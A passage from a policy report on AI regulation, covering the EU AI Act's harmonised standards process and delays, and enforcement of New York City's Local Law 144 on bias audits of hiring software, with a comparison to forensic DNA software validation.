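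The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no official statistics on who took part, and pointed to a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure doesn't answer the complaint, because a consultant paid by a technology company might well describe herself as independent, and the results are on a platform closed to the public.

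EU law gives four organisations a recognised place in standards work, and the EU budget helps pay for their participation. The Commission described what each organisation does in JTC 21 and reported the average yearly grant each receives, which covers its work on all standards, not just those for AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Part in JTC 21 | Average EU grant a year |
|---|---|---|---|
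| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussion | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups | €366,000 |

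None of the four represents human rights or equality groups as such. Some of these groups take part anyway, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

Unions and consumer groups take part in the standards committees, and one of the most important working groups has a convenor from a small-business body rather than a large technology company. Their difficulty is mostly a lack of resources. Lewis and colleagues note that multinationals can keep teams of experienced standards experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up with long and highly technical work. The Commission conceded that the four organisations face similar problems, citing the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills in standardisation. The national bodies vote on the finished draft, so ETUC can argue against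 a clause during drafting but cannot vote against it.

### The dispute over rights questions

Critics object to the power of standards committees as well as their membership. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that legislators should write laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. It also wanted the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check that new bills don't hand lawmaking to those bodies. On this view, unelected committee members shouldn't decide how much discrimination a recruitment tool may cause before it breaks the law.

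The Commission defended itself by saying that standardisation is a private activity, driven by the market and by consensus. It said its job is to check that a standard matches the law, and that it has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that. It also pointed to safeguards: anyone can comment during the enquiry, seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard.

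The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI, and much of the expertise with them. This is a fair point about conflicts of interest but a poor answer to the complaint, which mainly asked for disclosure. A committee can publish its members' employers without expelling anyone. Separately, the Commission concluded that it must refuse access to drafts, minutes and agendas, mainly because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It saw no overriding public interest in releasing them.

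CEN and CENELEC, in a reply attached to the Commission's, relied on their rule that working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter coordinated by ETUC, which had about 500 subscribers. That newsletter, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), works under the same rule and refers readers who want details of a standard to their national standards body, because all ongoing projects are confidential.

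Public access improves only at the end of the process. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies usually sell. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have challenged the Commission's response in court. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but it considers a text part of EU law only once it is cited, which happens after the committee has settled the wording.

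The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. In April she had singled out the committee's minutes and membership list as closed to the public, and whether they become public depends on how the Commission responds to her advice.

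### What the standards specify

The first standard to finish, EN 18286, is about quality management. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, control over a system's life cycle, documentation and consistency. Providers can use it to show that they meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to have written policies and procedures for, among other things:

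- complying with the Act, including when they modify a system;
- designing the system and checking the design;
- testing before, during and after development, and how often;
- managing data, from collection to deletion;
- monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents;
- assigning responsibility to managers and staff.

If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, an examiner can check whether it has a test procedure, whether staff followed it, who signed the results and whether the records still exist. These process requirements don't determine how good the results have to be, so a company with excellent records could decide that an impact ratio of 0.60 is good enough.

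Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to a number. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether what remains is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. So the Act does require a threshold, but the provider chooses it. JTC 21's draft on this subject is prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Bisconti and Galisai set out what a general standard can add here, which is a trail from each hazard to a control and from each control to a test. For the ranking software, the trail might look like this:

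1. Hazard: the software marks down career breaks, which puts women returning from parental leave at a disadvantage.
2. Control: the provider removes the length of career breaks from the data.
3. Test: the provider scores pairs of CVs that are identical except for a break.
4. Threshold: the average difference in score must stay below some value.

A process standard can make steps 1 to 3 compulsory and require the provider to write down step 4 before testing. Two providers could comply with it, one with a limit of half a point and the other with a limit of five points.

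Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. JTC 21 has drafts on bias (prEN 18283) and on data quality and governance (prEN 18284). Missing data on applicants' race or sex distorts New York's audits, and the Act helps with this problem by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In 2026 legislators extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. But a bias standard will still have to specify which bias metric to use, and several reasonable ones conflict.

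Robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, is hard to standardize for a different reason. A standard needs tests that give the same result in different laboratories, but many AI models give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai suggest redefining reproducibility so that a standard would require the measured properties to stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, rather than require identical outputs.

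Suppose a tool that reads X-rays may miss no more than 5 per cent of fractures, and in five runs of the same test it misses 4.4, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5.2 per cent. It passes if the average of 4.8 per cent counts, but fails if every run has to stay within the limit. If the provider may choose a single run to submit, it will presumably choose one that passes. A general standard could settle which of these rules applies without setting the 5 per cent limit itself.

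| Subject | What a process standard can require | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Written procedures, named managers, records | How good the results must be |
| Risk | A control and a test for every hazard | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Bias | An examination of the data, with documented measures | Which groups, which measure, what size of gap |
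| Robustness | Repeated tests under stated variations | The permitted error rate and spread |
| Logging | Records of inputs, outputs and model version | How long the gap between failure and discovery may be |

The Commission will press for standards that cover more than a company's processes. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 had to focus on the company because Article 17 does. The standards on bias and accuracy will better show how strictly the Commission applies the checklist.

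### The case for process standards

Companies have an interest in rules that let them set their own limits, but there are also good technical arguments for such rules, and Bisconti and Galisai make most of them. A standard for AI in general can't set a useful threshold, because tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is fine for moderating online comments would be unacceptable in diagnosis, and a limit strict enough for diagnosis would be too strict for moderation.

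AI is also usually one component of a larger system. How much harm a fraud score does depends on whether an investigator checks it and how fast the agency corrects mistakes, and the software's error rate measures neither. Providers also update their models often, so a product that passed a test in January may work differently by June. The January certificate is then of little use, but a company with a working procedure for retesting will notice the change.

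Without a common method, every provider also has to devise its own way to prove compliance, and every examiner has to learn a new one each time. CEN and CENELEC promise companies legal certainty and a clearer way to show that they comply.

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would define families of tests, and profiles for each sector would add numerical thresholds. A profile for clinical triage, for example, could set a minimum sensitivity and require confidence estimates to be reliable for every demographic group. This is a sensible design, but if the Commission cites a general standard before any sector profile exists, providers get the presumption of conformity and go on choosing their own limits.

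Vendors will likely settle into what Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance, meeting the visible minimum and doing too little about harm. Most Annex III providers will assess themselves, so they will face little of the independent auditing that prevented this in the model.

BEUC fears that a committee will decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. But a committee that writes a process standard mostly leaves that decision to the provider, which is further from the legislature than the committee is and has more to gain from accepting more risk.

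### Why rights end up in technical reports

In a European standard, drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. Only the parts they label normative count towards compliance. Standards bodies also publish technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements.

Lewis and colleagues found that issues of fundamental rights and ethics are confined to such reports, and gave two reasons. The first is that ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC don't allow their standards to deal with legal compliance, because a standard that included one country's law could become a barrier to trade. Harmonised standards get round this with an annex that maps each clause to an article of EU law. The second is that standards bodies are perceived to lack democratic legitimacy. Unelected engineers are reluctant to define dignity or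 equality, and many of their critics would also prefer that they didn't.

If the committee writes "shall" about a right from a charter, critics can fairly accuse it of making law, but if it doesn't, the right stays in a document that no provider has to follow. For example, a demand that employers consult workers before introducing AI might fill several pages of a technical report on social concerns and have no effect on any product.

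The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is as legally binding as a treaty, but individuals can't enforce all of it in court. They can rely on an EU provision only if it is clear, precise and unconditional. Lewis and colleagues point out that the Court of Justice has accepted this for the right to non-discrimination but not for the workers' right to information and consultation, which it held needs "more specific expression" in other law. A worker therefore can't enforce that right against a private employer by relying on the Charter alone. For most of the other rights, it is still unknown whether individuals can rely on them in court.

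Legislators added a separate tool for rights, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the Act. It binds deployers, the organisations that use a system, but only some of them: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer has to describe:

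1. how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
2. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
3. the specific risks of harm to them;
4. how humans will oversee the system;
5. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. A city that buys the fraud tool would have to do this, but a supermarket chain that uses high-risk software to rank job applicants generally would not.

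The fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 is largely separate from the standards. In its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission tied the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which apply to the product. It also asked for standards on quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43), but not on Article 27. No harmonised standard will cover how a city should assess its residents' rights, and a provider's compliance doesn't excuse the city from doing the assessment. The standards do affect the assessment in one way, because the city, as deployer, has to take account of the information the provider supplies about the system's risks and limits. If a standard allows vague information, the city's assessment will suffer.

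Article 27 also sets no risk threshold above which a deployer must abandon a system, though a deployer that finds a serious risk must plan for it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Act leaves open how much weight authorities will give these assessments.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that didn't want to wait for Europe had two well-known documents to work from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and free, and it groups the work under four functions:

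- Govern: set policies and assign responsibility.
- Map: work out the context and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for those risks and track them.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, and treat them.

NIST prescribes no risk tolerance, so each organisation sets and documents its own. Two banks could both follow NIST's framework with the same credit-scoring software, and one could withdraw the software at a disparity that the other accepted. NIST left the tolerance open because the framework is for any organisation of any size and NIST isn't a regulator. But a loan applicant learns very little from a bank's statement that it follows the framework until she also knows the bank's tolerance, which the bank doesn't have to publish.

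ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, built on the same template as the widely used ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows an outside body to examine an organisation and certify how it manages AI. The certificate doesn't cover the organisation's products, so a certified company can still sell a system that discriminates.

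The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17 and decided it couldn't, because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects one in fifty good applicants from a small immigrant community. The lender loses a few customers, which is a minor risk to its objectives. The rejected families may lose a home, and under the Act that is the loss to assess. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286 instead of adopting the international text.

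| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any organisation dealing with AI | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Whose risk | People, organisations and ecosystems | Mainly the organisation's objectives, with an assessment of effects on people | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who sets the risk tolerance | The organisation | The organisation | The provider, within the Act's requirements |
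| Outside check | None | Certificate for the management system | None required for most Annex III uses |
| Legal effect in the EU | None | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with the duties it covers |

### The delay

The Commission had asked for the first standards by 30 April 2025. That February, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. In October, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that delayed AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, in which case comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

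The shortcut speeds up publication but disadvantages the people with least access. People outside the committee can read a draft and object only during the enquiry, and under the shortcut even a good objection might not change the text that first gains legal effect. EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes to digital law. Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with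 late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers all the duties for high-risk AI systems, so it also delays the fundamental rights impact assessment, which does not need a harmonised standard.

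CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first harmonised standard under the Act and apparently still the only one in early December. If the original compliance date had stood, providers would have had to comply for ten weeks without any cited standard. In July, Danish Standards listed the other drafts at these stages.

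| Draft | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Enquiry until 16 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry over, comments under review before a new vote |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
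| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |

The quality management standard, which covers how a company organises itself, was the first to reach the public. The bias standard, which is closest to what charters promise, was among the last. That order probably reflects difficulty more than anyone's priorities, since quality management has decades of precedent in other industries.

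Legislators could have kept the Act's original date even though the standards were late. A provider can comply with the Act by its own methods, and where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any and might issue guidance instead. Legislators judged that keeping the date would raise companies' costs too much.

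The amendment also softens the quality management requirement, which EN 18286 covers. The 2024 Act let the smallest firms meet this requirement in a simplified way, and the amendment extends that option to all small and medium-sized enterprises, which are most of the companies in the EU.

The postponement also brings more systems under the Act's grace period. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model with no additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline. A company that starts selling recruitment software to private employers in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it in 2030 without having applied any of the standards, provided it hasn't significantly changed the design.

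## Auditing and enforcement: New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, so researchers have had time to study how employers respond to it, which is not yet possible for the EU's rules on high-risk AI. The law's text is far more complete than any charter clause, because it specifies who must comply, prescribes a formula, requires an independent audit and publication of the results, and sets fines. But it lets employers judge whether it applies to them, and in its first two years hardly anyone checked those judgments.

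### Duties and penalties

The City Council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, held two rounds of rulemaking and postponed the start twice. Besides the yearly bias audit and published summary, the law requires employers and employment agencies to tell candidates, at least ten business days before using a covered tool, that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company.

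The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If it means one tool, an employer who ignores the law for a year risks at most $547,500. If it means one applicant, an employer who screens a thousand people could owe more than that in a day.

Applicants can't sue under the law, but they can complain to the department. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three grounds for a complaint: the employer had no audit done, posted no summary, or gave no notice. A very low impact ratio isn't a ground, because the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, enforces the anti-discrimination law.

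The law's duties fall on employers, even though most of them rent their tools from vendors, because the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere. As a result, employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendors' systems or training data.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions. The department's rule then narrowed this to three situations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them:

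- the employer relies only on the tool's output;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 points out of 100, an interview 35 and work experience 25. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law probably no longer applies, although the software is the same and an applicant would notice no difference. The law probably wouldn't apply if the two had equal weights either, since the score must count for more than any other factor.

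Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The other 950 applicants lost their chance because of their rank, but the employer can argue that a person made every choice. Whether that argument holds depends on how the recruiter used the list, which only the employer knows.

The federal memoranda have the same weakness, since agencies judge for themselves whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision. But an agency that takes a listed use out of scope must at least write down why, while a New York employer that decides its tool is out of scope doesn't have to tell anyone.

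Some employers wanted the definition narrower still. One commenter on the draft rule, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published in October 2022, asked the department to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition. According to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying shaped the final wording.

### Searching for the audits

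For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

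The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Only 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Employers of Cornell graduates also offer mostly professional jobs, and results may differ for warehouse jobs, for example.

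Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and more widely, with six researchers spending hundreds of hours over 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software scores people, so the two figures don't give a rate of non-compliance, but the law's scope alone doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

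The audits were also difficult to track. Some employers erased the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same address. Of the 25 reports the researchers had for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, although the law forbids using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

Many of the audits they did find were poor:

- In 86 per cent, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.
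- 54 per cent contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require.
- 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data. In at least one, the auditor had used a random number generator to make up the applicants' scores.
- 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the missing people belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below four-fifths. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, 28 per cent could.

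The researchers also found identical results in reports from different employers, which they call silent duplicates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share the same underlying analysis. Pooled data may innocently explain the overlap, but a reader of any one report couldn't have known about it.

### What a missing audit means

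*Null Compliance* warns against concluding from these searches that most employers were breaking the law. It lists seven reasons why a search might find nothing, some of them lawful.

| Reason for finding nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
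| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and kept the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where nobody finds them | Probably, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the others should, so they can't calculate a compliance rate. The paper calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which is a way to comply that a legislator might even welcome.

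The department has powers that the students lacked, but it had rarely used them.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (report 2024-N-6). The auditors interviewed officials, read the procedures, tested the complaints line and reviewed the department's own checks. They judged the enforcement "ineffective".

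The department had received only two complaints in two years. To see why, the auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general information line, and nine never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing. The low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that employers comply, because an applicant would first have to suspect that software had scored her, know about the law, and reach the department.

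The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Nobody has ruled on these, and some companies may account for several. Still, the 32 came from lists that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the review covered only companies that had made some effort to comply, and no employers that had published nothing.

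The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had given the reasons six months earlier, when she told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

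In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is true but means little when so few people have looked. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, bring in technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Citing a lack of resources, it would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to find violations without a complaint, or commit to investigating all of the 17 possible violations.

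*Null Compliance* had said the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow such investigations, and the department's answer about resources suggests that money was the real obstacle. Timko and Schmidt, who give the most detailed account of the reply, work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DCI also produced all the silent duplicates that Gerchick and colleagues found.

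### Why an employer might keep quiet

Publishing a bad impact ratio satisfies Local Law 144, but the law doesn't protect employers from liability for what they disclose, so anyone who wants to sue for discrimination can use the ratio as evidence.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the incentive works. Suppose an audit costs $10,000. An employer with a bad ratio thinks that publishing it carries a 2 per cent chance of a claim that would cost $1 million, or $20,000 on average. Publishing therefore costs it $30,000. Silence costs the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine, which is at most $547,500 a year if each tool counts as one violation. Silence is cheaper as long as the chance of getting caught is below

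30,000 / 547,500 = 5.5 per cent.

An employer with a good ratio pays only for the audit, so its break-even point is 10,000 / 547,500, or 1.8 per cent. If the true chance is between 1.8 and 5.5 per cent, only employers with good ratios publish them, and the public record makes hiring software look fairer than it is. Below 1.8 per cent, neither employer has a financial reason to publish. Two complaints in two years suggest that the chance in New York was below 1.8 per cent, and that the companies that published did so out of caution or because a clean audit is good advertising.

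Some evidence supports this account. In the Cornell search, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

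Many employers in the larger collection did publish unflattering numbers, which fits less neatly with suppression. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits they collected. All of these low ratios concerned race, or race combined with sex, and some groups were very small, so employers may have thought the ratios easy to explain. Suppression probably accounts for some of the missing audits, but nobody can say how many.

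The federal retreat from disparate impact changes employers' incentives to publish audit results. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls traditional civil rights law one of the few tools for holding employers to account when automated systems violate workers' rights. If the EEOC no longer acts on a low impact ratio, employers have less reason to fear publishing one. But publication also achieves less, because the law relied on others to act on the numbers.

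### A more active department in 2026

As far as the city's website shows, the law and the rule didn't change in 2026. In August the department's page still pointed to the 2021 law, the rule and the answers it had published in June 2023. But Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January, appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division.

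The department can also act without waiting for complaints. In February it inspected employment agencies across the city over illegal fees and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses in a week (DCWP, 2026). It could send similar letters to large employers asking which hiring software they use.

Local Law 144 doesn't seem to have been a priority so far. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a survey from April, covers hidden fees, subscriptions, gig work and employment agencies but not the hiring law. Interest seemed to be growing by the autumn. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, and in November WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their hiring tools.

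### When an audit meets the standard and still falls short

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily better ones. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in forensic science, where audits have serious consequences.

When a DNA sample from a crime scene is a mixture from several people, laboratories use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sample points to a particular person. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025. Before using such software in real cases, a laboratory must test it in an internal validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the study must include. Judges can treat compliance with the standard as a reason to let a jury hear the evidence.

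The researchers analysed five reports on STRmix from four American laboratories, more than 280 pages in all, in three steps:

1. They extracted every requirement in the standard, meaning every action that follows the word "shall", and read each one as leniently as its wording allowed. By that reading, all five audits complied.
2. They worked out what the standard was meant to achieve, from its own text and an official factsheet. The main aim was to establish limits, so that a laboratory would know for which kinds of sample the software isn't reliable enough.
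3. They compared the audits with those aims, and traced each gap back to the wording.

None of the five audits used the software's errors to set such limits. One laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though it had not stated any expectations beforehand. Another described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

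Some audits also tested the software with information that nobody has in a real case. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample and enter that number into the software, but two laboratories entered the true number in their main accuracy tests. In New York's own laboratory, analysts had underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures.

Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to the verbs in the requirements. Laboratories "shall address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and they can satisfy both requirements with a paragraph of discussion. A stricter clause might require the laboratory to state a maximum error rate before testing, measure the rate with analysts' own estimates, and not use the software on any kind of sample for which the rate exceeds the maximum.

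The study has limits. Three of the five audits were older than the standard and only one claimed to comply with it, so the study shows more about what the wording permits than about what the standard caused. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers also often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving DNA evidence.

New York City's hiring law has a formula precise enough that an outsider can spot a wrong ratio, but until recently there was little risk in ignoring it. ASB 018 has nearly the opposite problem, because it matters a great deal in court but its requirements are so loose that a weak audit can pass. In both cases, people are more reassured by the word "audited" than they should be.

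### Possible remedies

Proactive inspection addresses null compliance most directly. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, so an inspector can ask an employer how much weight it gives a score and check the answer against its records. Inspectors could start with the leads the Comptroller's staff used, such as EEOC cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Inspections need no new law, but they need people who understand both software and discrimination, which the department said in 2025 it didn't have. Inspections would also raise the chance of getting caught, and an employer's decision about whether to comply depends on that chance.

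A public register would make audits easier to find. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file each audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. The agency would publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. Students wouldn't have to search for half an hour, and employers couldn't quietly replace a bad report.

However, an employer that has decided its tool isn't covered wouldn't file anything. The state Comptroller found a similar weakness in the city's oversight of its own AI, which, according to City & State (2026), relies on agencies to report the tools they use. A register would work better if employers also had to file their reasons for claiming an exemption, as the EU requires of providers, because filing nothing would then itself be a breach. *Null Compliance* goes further and proposes covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how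 the employer says it uses the result.

Audits would improve if auditors had access to the systems, but Local Law 144 doesn't entitle them to see anything. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like on a system without seeing the model's proprietary weights and parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The city can't easily compel a vendor in another state to cooperate, but it could forbid local employers to use a tool whose vendor refuses. Access is of limited use without records, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists missing documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

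The most contested remedy is to test outcomes and attach consequences to them. *Null Compliance* suggests a minimum impact ratio, while conceding that any such floor would be arbitrary and blunt. A floor would stop an employer from complying just by publishing a ratio of 0.33. It would also tempt employers to adjust scores by race or sex, a temptation the Office of Legal Counsel objects to. The floor would have to apply to each kind of job separately, because pooled figures could hide failures. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools passed bias audits and still discriminated by race and role.

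A regulator could instead run its own tests, for example by sending an employer pairs of applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex. This wouldn't require the employer to cooperate or agree that the law applies. But such tests detect only unequal treatment of otherwise identical people, so they would miss a tool that disadvantages a group through an apparently neutral requirement.

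## Notice, explanation and human review

Few applicants in New York City have complained about hiring software, probably in part because few knew that software had scored them. Charters promise notice, explanation and human review to keep people from being scored without knowing it.

Notice, explanation and human review are promised to each person, so an inspector can pull a hundred files and check whether each person received them. A bias audit, by contrast, describes how a tool treats groups. The charter wording in the table comes from the Blueprint.

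| Clause | What the charter asks for | What a testable rule must add | How an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | People should know that an automated system is in use | A deadline and a list of contents | Compare the dates of the decision and the notice |
| Explanation | People should understand how and why the system contributed to the outcome | Which reasons, data and scores the company must disclose, and in how much detail | Change the stated reason, rerun the software and see whether the result changes |
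| Human review | People should reach someone who can quickly consider and remedy a problem | A deadline, a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision, and a log | Compute reply times and reversal rates from the log |

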